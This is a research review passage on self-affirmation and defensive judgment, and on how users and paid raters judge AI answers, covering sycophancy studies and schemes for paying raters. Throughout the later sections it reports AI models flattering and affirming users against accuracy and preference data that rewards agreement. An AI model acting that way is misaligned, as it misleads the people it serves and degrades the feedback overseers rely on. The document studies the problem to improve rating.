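Researchers have done much more meta-analysis on self-affirmation, most of it in health research, where the threat is a warning about something a person does. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015), by the psychologist Tracy Epton and four colleagues, combined 144 experimental tests. It analyzed three outcomes separately, which avoids averaging unlike things.

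| Outcome | Tests | People | Effect (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intending to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Changing behaviour | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

Acceptance is the outcome closest to defensive judgment. With an effect of 0.17, a randomly chosen affirmed person would be more accepting than a randomly chosen unaffirmed person about 55% of the time. The effect is between a quarter and two-fifths as large as the significant effects in the death penalty and abortion experiments. An experiment would need more than 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, but the average acceptance test had about 100 people in total.

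The largest effect is on behaviour, which is surprising. Self-affirmation is supposed to make people accept a warning, then intend to change, and then perhaps do so, and an effect normally shrinks at each step. *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015), a separate meta-analysis, found that a study's effect on intentions did not predict its effect on behaviour. The exercise may change behaviour by another route, or the behaviour figure may be too high. The behaviour tests averaged about 59 people each, against 87 for intentions and 101 for acceptance, and when only successful studies are published, effects are most exaggerated in small studies. The intervals for behaviour and acceptance also overlap, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

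In her summary of the work, Epton explains that her team searched databases, asked for unpublished studies through mailing lists, and kept 41 of 894 papers. No statistical test for publication bias appears in her summary or in the paper's abstract. Asking for unpublished work helps only as far as researchers respond, and those with a failed experiment from years ago have little reason to.

He (2016), in the doctoral dissertation *The impact of self-affirmation on defensive processing of health messages*, pooled 55 studies with 10,611 people and examined several components of defensiveness separately. Affirmed people thought the message was more effective, felt more at risk, were more confident that the recommended action would help, and were more likely to change their behaviour. These effects were all small. Self-affirmation also reduced the bad feelings caused by frightening messages, but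 there was little evidence that changes in emotion explained the other benefits.

The two meta-analyses agree on the overall effect but disagree about when the exercise works, which matters more for anyone who wants to use it. Epton's meta-analysis found that writing about personal values was the most effective version, while He's found that exercises built on desirable traits worked best. More seriously, He's meta-analysis found that the exercise worked best for people to whom the message had little personal relevance and failed for those to whom it was highly relevant. Steele's theory predicts the opposite, because people with more to fear have more defensiveness to remove. The baseball experiment on the commuter train and the 2009 review of health research had both fit Steele's prediction. Epton's meta-analysis found that the effect did not depend on how many people in a sample fell short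 of health guidelines, which supports neither side.

Single studies that found no effect add little to this. *The Inability of Self-affirmations to Decrease Defensive Bias* (2015) found no reduction in defensive bias among 110 heavy-drinking students, and *A pilot randomised test of a self-affirmation implementation intention intervention* (2018) found no effect on how 65 people who ate too much salt responded to a warning about it. Samples this small would usually fail to detect a true effect of 0.17. The most recent large meta-analysis, *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (2025), combined 129 tests, but it concerns how people feel, not how they judge unwelcome information.

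### Eleven political experiments

In March 2018, a group of political scientists tried to get around selective publication. One of them asked colleagues for "file drawer" studies (experiments that were run but not published) on self-affirmation and politics, whatever the results. The group excluded none of the studies it was offered. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2021) reports the results, which cover 11 experiments by eight teams, three of which published their own articles while the project was under way.

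The teams had not planned their work together, so the exercises, samples and outcomes differed. The samples ranged from 130 people to about 3,800. The outcomes included belief in conspiracy theories, dislike of the other party, attitudes to immigration and ratings of news articles. They also included factual beliefs about insurgent attacks in Iraq, the number of jobs in the economy and global temperatures.

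The largest experiment used online versions of Cohen and colleagues' values essay and food list. Participants had to wait 30 seconds before they could move on from the writing task. Everyone then answered two questions about their interest in politics and rated 13 conspiracy theories, some of which appeal to liberals (the Bush administration knew about the September 11 attacks in advance) and some to conservatives (global warming is a hoax).

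Lyons and colleagues put every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and found no overall effect in any experiment. Because the theory predicts a benefit only for people who feel threatened, they then estimated how much more the exercise did for the relevant group, such as strong partisans, than for everybody else. Averaged over all the experiments, the difference was 0.00, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.006. In most cases a negative number would have meant that the exercise was working, so the interval is consistent with an average added benefit of only about a hundredth of the scale.

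Only one of 23 separate estimates was clearly different from zero, and it came from 122 people who saw a graph of global temperatures. Chance alone would produce about one such result among that many estimates.

The pooled figure is less conclusive than its narrow interval suggests. Lyons and colleagues urge caution because the outcomes differ so much. The average also depends mostly on the largest experiments, which did not show people any new information. Five of the 11 experiments did nothing more than give people the exercise and then ask for their opinions. That design tests whether people who feel secure express milder views, but defensive judgment is about how people rate information they have just received.

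The closest match to defensive judgment is an experiment in which 455 people rated news coverage that treated climate change either as real or as a hoax. The self-affirmation exercise had no detectable effect on ratings of either version (0.01 for each, with intervals from −0.06 to 0.07). The intervals are wide enough that an effect as large as the one found in health is still possible.

### A repeat in the same schools

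If two experiments differ in procedure, setting and participants, any of these might explain why only one worked. *New Evidence on Self-Affirmation Effects and Theorized Sources of Heterogeneity* (2017) removed most of these differences by repeating an earlier large trial in the same setting with the same procedures. Both trials tested whether short writing exercises about values reduce the achievement gap between racial groups of pupils, and the earlier one had found lasting benefits.

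This time the exercise had no effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a benefit larger than 0.10. The two results differed by more than chance would explain. The researchers then tested the conditions under which theorists had proposed the exercise works, but none explained the difference.

This study measured school achievement, not defensiveness. In schools, the exercise is meant to relieve pupils' worry that they will confirm a stereotype about their group, and no one has to rate an unwelcome message. The result is therefore not direct evidence against the health findings. It does show that a positive result from a large, well-run study of self-affirmation can fail to replicate under nearly identical conditions, for reasons nobody could identify. Lyons and colleagues also cite a later district-wide trial that traced the exercise's effects to the school's context and to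 how seriously pupils took the writing, so the debate continues in education too.

### Why the results clash

Defenders of self-affirmation can argue that the political experiments didn't threaten anyone. *Reconceptualizing Self-Affirmation With the Trigger and Channel Framework* (2019) proposes that the exercise changes behaviour when a person faces a psychological threat, has the means to change, and does the exercise at the right moment. Its evidence from pooled health studies supports this, and Epton's finding that the exercise did more when the health risk was close at hand fits too. The five political experiments that presented no information are open to this objection. Lyons and colleagues reply that a question about the other party already threatens strong partisans, and that earlier, successful political studies did not manipulate threat either, though they accept that nobody can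 be sure without manipulating it. But the other six experiments did present information, and they did no better. The finding by He that the exercise fails when a message is highly relevant also fits poorly with the idea that more threat brings more benefit.

Online delivery is a weaker explanation. Most of the political experiments ran on the internet, where a participant can type one dull sentence and move on. Researchers also rarely check whether the writing has made anyone feel more secure, because asking might itself affirm them. But Epton's team found no difference between delivering the exercise one-to-one and delivering it in other ways, and some of the successful political studies also used online workers, including a 2017 study on genetically modified food that had 509 participants.

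Partisans may have less reason than people facing a health risk to accept unwelcome facts. A smoker who accepts a warning admits her own mistake and can act on it, while a partisan who accepts an unwelcome fact concedes something to an opposing group and gains nothing. This is plausible and would explain why the pooled results are positive in health and near zero in politics. But the founding experiments on the death penalty and abortion were political, so if self-affirmation does not work on political beliefs, their results also need explaining.

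Those experiments suggest that the outcome measured matters as much as the topic. In the first, the essay improved students' ratings of an unwelcome report but did not change their attitudes. Most teams in the 2021 project measured attitudes and beliefs, so their null results are compatible with a small benefit to how people rate evidence. That benefit is the relevant one for preference raters, who judge answers and need not change their minds.

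Inflated early results are the explanation with the most direct support. Lyons and colleagues list the earlier political studies that had encouraged them. Three had between 35 and 43 students and compared affirmed people with people who had written about failing to live up to a value, so part of the difference may come from making the second group feel worse. Several others only just passed the usual threshold of p = 0.05, with values of 0.050, 0.047 and 0.043. Real effects in studies with adequate samples produce many values far below the threshold, so a cluster just under it suggests that researchers or journals selected what to report. The benefits also depended on a different factor each time, such as party, worldview or strength of American identity, and researchers had rarely tested the same combination twice.

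Such selection would mean that the true effect is smaller than the published one, but not necessarily zero. The health estimate of 0.17 may still be too high for the same reasons. On present evidence, self-affirmation probably makes people slightly more willing to accept health warnings, and it does little or nothing to soften political beliefs. It is still unclear whether it makes people rate unwelcome political evidence more fairly. To find out, Lyons and colleagues recommend repeating the early experiments exactly, with plans published in advance and far larger samples. Repeating the abortion debate experiment, which had 64 students, would take more than a thousand people if the true effect is about as large as the one in health.

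## How users and paid raters judge AI answers

The experiments described so far tested students, smokers and voters. AI companies collect judgments from users, who vote on the answers they receive, and from paid raters, who compare answers. Researchers have studied these groups mainly to find out why AI models flatter people. They have good evidence that people favour answers that agree with them, weaker evidence about why, and only a few trials of ways to make raters judge better.

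### Agreement in preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset made for the AI company Anthropic, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. They had a language model, GPT-4, compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features.

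The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters was right for about 72% on the same data, so the 23 features seem to capture most of what a reward model could learn from it. Other things being equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest, and truthful answers also did better. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, a rise in an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56% corresponds to a lead of only about a quarter of a point in reward score, although later training can amplify it.

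Sharma and colleagues also compared well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistake with answers that corrected it. People tended to prefer the correct answer, but not reliably.

An answer that agrees with a user who is right is a good answer, so a fair test has to check whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) did this for three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They describe the Anthropic data as the work of crowdworkers playing the part of a user. The Chatbot Arena data came from a public website where people vote between two answers, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers.

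The researchers, who work at Meta, kept only conversations in which the user made a claim. They had a language model judge whether the claim was valid and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. On 299 examples, the model matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The table shows how often the answer people preferred was more agreeable than the other answer.

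| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | 1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. When the two answers differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The gaps were in the same direction with two other automated graders.

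Even these modest gaps overstate the problem, because many come from cases where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points among the Anthropic crowdworkers and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena, as one would hope. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims may still learn that agreement in general earns a reward. The comparisons also don't hold the rest of the answer constant. If the better of two models in Chatbot Arena is also the more agreeable one, its answers will win for reasons that have nothing to do with agreement.

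### Conversations with agreeable assistants

Experiments can hold more of the answer constant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but participants did not know that. They read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with an AI model that the researchers had set up either to affirm them or not.

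The table shows how much the affirming replies changed participants' average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again. Each person saw only one kind of reply, so participants did not compare replies directly as preference raters do. The experiments had no neutral reply because the team found that people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The gap in quality ratings could therefore mean that people liked the affirmation, disliked the disapproval, or both.

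Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, filled both gaps in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 adults to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three versions of the same model. One affirmed the user's views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning. The versions were unlabeled, and their order varied. When asked which version they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the affirming one, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

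When explaining their choice, people who chose the affirming version were more likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice.

In another of the team's experiments, 391 people talked to either the affirming or the neutral version and rated the support they got. The affirming version scored higher on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and on making people feel valued (0.73), but barely differed on practical advice and new perspectives (0.07). However, 1,364 people in a three-week study found conversations with the affirming version more helpful overall. When asked specifically about information, people seem to notice that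 flattery adds none, but they seem to give it credit when the question is broad.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compare how much people like an assistant with how reliable it is. They made four versions of one model by changing its instructions. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one was mildly flattering, one was strongly flattering, and one had no special instructions. They first tested the versions on factual questions in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions (content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

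| Version | Correct after pressure (%) | How much lower the accuracy-first version scored on respect | How much lower it scored on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9 | | |
| No special instructions | 59.6 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The accuracy-first version also scored 0.52 lower on trust than the version with no special instructions. The four versions scored about the same on a general knowledge test without pressure, so the instructions changed the model's responses to people more than its knowledge.

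Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of policy, where no answer was correct, so this doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. In a further experiment with 198 people, the four versions gave feedback on participants' emails, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ reliably.

### Defensiveness and other explanations

None of these studies measured or varied how threatened people felt, so the preference may have causes other than defensive judgment.

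One reason people may rate affirming replies highly is that they sincerely believe them. A woman who thinks she was right to refuse her brother a loan will consider a reply that agrees with her more accurate than one that doesn't. The reply may also create the belief. In Cheng and colleagues' largest experiment, people who read a disapproving reply rated themselves at about 3.3 out of 7 for being in the right, and people who read an affirming one at about 5.3. They had therefore already been persuaded, or not, by the time they judged the reply, and people usually think well of an argument that has just persuaded them. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, an article about the same research, participants considered the affirming and the disapproving AI equally objective, so they don't seem to have knowingly chosen comfort over honesty.

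Politeness might also affect ratings, so Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human-like tone and others in a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no reliable difference to quality ratings or to the effect of affirmation on them, which is good evidence that people prefer affirming replies for more than their friendly wording. Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the effect of tone from that of how often the model disagreed, because their instructions changed both. Their accuracy-first version lost most on respect, even though they had told it to be respectful. People may feel that an assistant is rude whenever it tells them they are wrong, however gently, which would make their judgments of politeness hard to tell apart from defensiveness.

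Ease is a better rival explanation, at least for the study where people chose which assistant to keep talking to. People can reasonably prefer an easy conversation without thinking that the other assistant's arguments were weak, but in preference data this looks the same as a judgment of quality.

Trust in the source and agreement with the reader seem to raise ratings separately. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People rated the supposedly human replies 0.64 points higher for quality, but the advantage of affirming replies was about the same under both labels.

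Naveed and Fain's results are the closest to what defensiveness would predict. Their flattering versions earned no more approval than the one with no special instructions, while the version that disagreed more earned much less. That looks more like a penalty for contradiction than a taste for praise. Ibrahim and colleagues' affirming assistant did beat a neutral one that challenged nobody, but they had removed the validating language from the neutral assistant, whereas Naveed and Fain's unmodified model already agreed with users' stated opinions between 72% and 80% of the time on standard tests. People may want a certain amount of affirmation and be indifferent to more.

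Some participants also seemed to take the criticism in. Participants' confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 3.6% of those with the unmodified one. The difference across all four versions narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers did not report whether the people who lost confidence also gave low ratings, but the pattern fits the earlier Bayesian example, in which a person can rate a source harshly and still revise a belief because of it.

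Defensiveness probably explains part of the preference, but nobody has measured how much. If ease explains much of it, raters need a more specific question, which accountability, accuracy incentives and self-affirmation don't provide.

### One's own conversation and a stranger's

All of these participants judged replies to themselves or to someone they were pretending to be. A paid rater often reads a stranger's conversation and has no stake in whether the stranger behaved well. The best available evidence on whether this matters comes from comparing Bhattacharjee and colleagues' three datasets. The table shows the gap again, in percentage points, for different kinds of user claims. A positive number means people preferred the more agreeable answer.

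| User's claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Disputed, moral or interpersonal | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena users and Anthropic crowdworkers behaved alike on valid factual claims. On invalid moral claims, where agreement is hardest to defend, the users preferred the agreeable answer much more strongly than the crowdworkers did. As claims went from low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers. This is consistent with real users becoming more self-protective when the matter is serious, while people playing the role of a user become more careful.

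But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to raters. Some visitors to Chatbot Arena may also type in claims they don't believe, to see how the models respond. The contrast therefore supports the idea that paid raters are less biased than users, but can't establish it.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, affirming replies gained 0.46 points on quality when people discussed their own conflicts, compared with 0.64 and 0.90 for imagined conflicts. If a personal stake were what mattered, the gain should have been largest for people's own conflicts. This comparison isn't clean either, since people with imagined conflicts read a single reply, while people with real ones had a whole conversation. The forum had also judged against the person in every imagined conflict, whereas some participants may have been right in their own. Still, the results suggest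 that people can become defensive on someone else's behalf simply by taking that person's side.

That may be a reason not to tell raters to imagine they are the user. The Anthropic crowdworkers played a user but showed little bias on invalid moral claims, so the instruction alone probably doesn't cause the problem. Cheng and colleagues had participants enter the role more deeply by writing a message to the other person in the conflict and rating how far they felt in the right. The forum's users, who read the same stories as outsiders, had reached the opposite verdict.

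A rater can also be defensive about a stranger's conversation if it touches on the rater's own beliefs. Sharma and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues would both have missed this, because they measured whether an answer agreed with the user, not with the rater. Suppose a user makes a false claim about immigration, and half the raters share the user's view. Those raters give extra credit to answers that endorse the claim, while the other half give extra credit to answers that correct it. The two biases cancel, so the data show no preference for agreement even though every rater is biased. The small gap in Community Alignment could reflect fair judgment or this kind of cancellation. Researchers would need to know what each rater believed to tell which.

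### Bonuses and extra work for paid reviewers

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of an incentive for people checking AI output. The researchers recruited 2,784 people from Prolific to check greenhouse gas emissions figures in company reports. Each person saw the same ten tables, with a suggested figure for each that supposedly came from an AI, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

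The researchers randomly varied three things. Half the participants learned just before starting that the most accurate 10% would get a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 that everyone received. Half had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest. The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

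The bonus did not improve accuracy, but this may reflect the size of the bonus more than the effect of payment in general. Someone with an average chance of finishing in the top 10% had an expected bonus of 7.5 pence, about 4% of the basic fee. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the bonus out of reach, or may already have been trying their best.

The mistakes suggest that participants lacked knowledge rather than effort. They caught 82% of suggestions with a mistyped figure and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules explaining which figures count. Only 21% properly judged a correct suggestion that required specialist knowledge. A bonus can't make people give answers they don't know. In the unemployment surveys, by contrast, payment worked mainly on people who had been holding back an answer they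 knew, whereas people checking a company's emissions have no party loyalty to protect.

Participants who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. In the raw comparison, their accuracy was slightly higher than that of other participants (68% against 66%, a statistically significant difference), but accuracy did not differ in a regression that controlled for factors such as age, attitudes to AI and time taken. The extra work probably made people more reluctant to reject suggestions and had little net effect on accuracy with this mix of tables.

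The mix of right and wrong suggestions determines whether reluctance to reject them raises or lowers overall accuracy. If the extra work makes people 10 percentage points less likely to reject any suggestion, accuracy falls by 10 points on the wrong suggestions and rises by 10 on the right ones. With four wrong and three right, overall accuracy falls by about 1.4 points. If an AI were right 95% of the time, the same reluctance would raise overall accuracy by 9 points, but reviewers would catch fewer of its errors.

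Making raters accountable by requiring a written justification only when they go against an expected verdict will probably lead them to go along with it more often. Asking for the same explanation whichever answer they choose avoids this. Beck and colleagues suggest another solution, in which one group judges the suggestions and a different group corrects the ones the first group rejects.

The quality of the first three suggestions made no difference to how people judged the later ones, so participants did not form a lasting view of the AI from early experience. Their existing attitudes to AI, which 1,230 of them had reported in a survey a week earlier, mattered more. More sceptical participants were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, although they also wrongly rejected more correct figures. This shows that raters' opinions can affect their judgments even when every question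 has a right answer. It doesn't show that anyone was defending a belief, because people who already think well of AI will reasonably check it less.

Beck and colleagues cite one earlier trial that found performance pay led online workers to put in more effort, and others, including a 2011 experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen, that found no effect. Raising the fixed fee didn't consistently improve the quality of the work either.

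### Having to answer for one's ratings

The accountability study closest to judging AI answers predates today's AI models. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) studied people who worked with an automated aid that sometimes failed to flag a problem and sometimes gave wrong advice. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors in both situations than those who were not accountable or were accountable for something else.

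This fits Lerner and Tetlock's view that accountability helps when people know about it in advance and the audience wants accuracy. It also suggests that the effect depends on what raters have to explain. A rater who has to answer for her speed or the number of tasks she completes has no extra reason to look for mistakes.

Accountability made Skitka and colleagues' participants more alert when monitoring a machine. This is useful for rating AI answers, because a tired rater who accepts a fluent answer without checking it will miss errors whatever her beliefs. But the participants' own beliefs were not in question, so the study does not show whether accountability would also make a rater fairer to an answer she dislikes. Hall's review gives some reason for doubt, since it lists flawed performance evaluations among the harms linked to accountability. However, managers who appraise their staff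 may have to face the people they judge, unlike Skitka and colleagues' participants.

None of the trials of bonuses, corrections and accountability described here had people choose between two AI answers, tested self-affirmation, or made raters answerable to someone whose opinions they couldn't guess.

### Ratings that change from one time to the next

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no existing view, although every remedy for defensive judgment assumes they do. They draw on a long line of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

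The researchers searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rated answers from AI models, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request to an AI was, 240 of 673 were (36%).

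Forty-four of the inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved the same prompt and answer. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of these the rater had no real preference. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to a reply to "Hello" that returned the greeting and offered help. In another 14, the rater seemed to have switched between reasonable ways of judging the answer. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a person could see as balanced or evasive. Most of the other cases looked like inattention.

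PluriHarms compared requests that meant the same thing in different words. About one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 and a reworded version 0. The analysis covers only seven pairs of requests, three of them equivalent in meaning, so it is better evidence that large swings happen than of how common they are.

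Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Averaging over many raters would largely cancel out random inconsistency, but not a systematic difference like this one. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, because someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers haven't tested whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

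Accountability may not help raters who have no opinion. A rater who must explain a score for "Hello" will find a reason for it, much as Tetlock and Boettger's students found meaning in irrelevant details about Robert.

Checks for consistency would not catch defensive raters either. A rater who always marks down answers that contradict her politics will give them the same low score each time. She would be among the most reliable raters in the dataset by Ghafouri and colleagues' measure, and a company that dropped inconsistent raters would give her opinions more weight.

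## Paying raters when no right answer is known

Paying raters for accuracy requires a correct answer to check their responses against. Researchers had fact-checkers' verdicts in the headline experiments, and in the inflation study they could wait a year for the actual figure. When a rater compares two AI answers to a request for career advice, there is no verdict or later figure to use. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why firms find preference raters hard to assess. Careful raters can legitimately prefer different answers, so an unusual choice isn't necessarily a mistake. Firms also can't judge a rater by the finished model, because training pools the choices of many raters, often together with AI-generated data.

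According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several substitutes for a known answer, mostly with inattentive raters in mind.

### Three imaginary raters

Suppose every comparison has one answer that agrees with a belief many raters hold and one that contradicts it, and the agreeing answer is better half the time. A careful rater picks the better answer 90% of the time and errs only at random. A guesser flips a coin. A biased rater always picks the agreeing answer. The table shows each rater's chance, in percent, of earning the payment on one item.

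| What earns the payment | Careful | Guesser | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being right on a check item where the agreeing answer is better | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| Being right on a check item where the contradicting answer is better | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Matching an unbiased expert who is right 95% of the time | 86 | 50 | 50 |
| Matching a careful rater | 82 | 50 | 50 |
| Matching a biased rater with the same belief | 50 | 50 | 100 |
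| Repeating one's own earlier choice | 82 | 50 | 100 |

The careful rater earns more than the guesser under every rule except the one that pays for matching a biased rater. The biased rater earns more than the careful one under half of the rules.

### Check items

A check item is a rating task with a known right answer, hidden among a rater's other tasks. A firm could include ten of them and pay a $5 bonus for getting at least nine right. If the items are clear, a rater who reads them all is certain to earn the bonus. The chance is 74% for a rater who reads 80% of them and guesses the rest, 24% for one who reads half and guesses the rest, and 1% for one who only guesses.

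Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good check item has a nearly certain answer and looks like an ordinary task. If careful people split evenly on an item, it can't separate a thoughtful rater from one who guesses at random. If raters can spot the check items, they can work carefully on only those. The researchers suggest using a few dozen to a hundred check items, because raters can more easily game a small set.

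They tested the second requirement on 90 people from Prolific, who each chose the safer of two AI answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were check items, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people the check items looked like the other comparisons, and for the other 45 they contained a sentence saying which response to select. With the disguised items, people who passed the check were right on 92.2% of the remaining seven comparisons, and people who failed were right on 81.1%. With the obvious items, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

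This is a real trial on preference data, but it shows less about incentives than its title suggests. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the comparison can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. It does show that check items help to find careful raters, but two items are very few, since a guesser passes both a quarter of the time. With 45 people per version, the difference between the two gaps (11 points and 7) could also easily be chance. Few of the tasks touched beliefs that anyone would defend, and one was about the best way to smuggle weapons past customs.

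The researchers' method for finding check items is a bigger problem for agreement bias. They run a reward model over the unrated pairs and keep those where it predicts people's preference most confidently. In most of six preference datasets, the model matched the human label more than 90% of the time on its most confident tenth of pairs. But a reward model trained on biased raters' judgments will be confident when the better answer is also the agreeable one. When the truth is unwelcome, it will be less confident, or confident in the wrong answer. A firm that picks check items this way will probably end up with many like those in the first row of the table, where the biased rater gets a perfect score. The researchers suggest having human experts filter the model's selection, which would help if the experts looked for this problem.

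### Matching an expert

When no answer is certain, a firm can have an expert rate some of the same items and pay raters each time they match the expert. In the model by Liu and colleagues, a rater reads an item with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If p is the share of careful raters who prefer the first answer and q is the chance that the expert does, the rater matches the expert with probability 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

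If p and q are both 95%, a rater who reads everything matches the expert 90.5% of the time. If they are both 70%, the rater matches 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 10 cents a match, reading a hundred of these close comparisons would earn a rater only 80 cents more than guessing.

Many comparisons are close. In three of the four preference datasets the researchers examined, a firm would need to check roughly 100 to 500 of a rater's choices to tell with reasonable confidence whether the rater was working carefully, even with the best possible test. They point out that a firm with enough expert time for this could have the experts do the rating, but would then need a way to check the experts.

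A cheaper version uses spot checks. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied it for students who grade one another's essays. A teaching assistant regrades a random few, and the student earns a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those and a fixed amount for all other grading. Suppose reading an item properly takes effort worth 5 cents to the rater and raises the chance of matching the expert from 50% to 90%. If the firm checks one item in ten, the reward for a match must be at least $1.25, because 0.1 × 0.4 × $1.25 is 5 cents. If it checks one in twenty, the reward must be at least $2.50.

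Paying raters to match an expert discourages agreement bias only to the extent that the expert is free of it. If the expert shares a rater's belief and gives it the same extra credit, the rater will be paid for the biased rating every time.

### Matching other raters

The simplest rule that needs no expert pays raters for matching each other. A rater might find the contradicting answer better but expect 70% of the others to choose the agreeing one. If a match earns $1, she can expect 30 cents for choosing honestly and 70 cents for choosing the popular answer. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of paying for agreement, since people who think they are in the minority have a reason to hide what they noticed. Raters could also earn the full payment without reading anything if they all picked the first answer.

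Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that compare raters' reports and are meant to make honest, careful work pay best. One rule, which Gao and colleagues describe, pays 1 for a match and subtracts the rate at which the two raters would match by chance, given how often each picks each answer on other tasks. Two raters who always pick the first answer match every time, but their chance rate is also 1, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0. Two careful raters match 82% of the time and pick the first answer about half the time, so each earns 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32 on average. If the firm shuffles the order of the answers, two biased raters who share a belief also pick the first answer about half the time. They match on every item, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than the careful pair.

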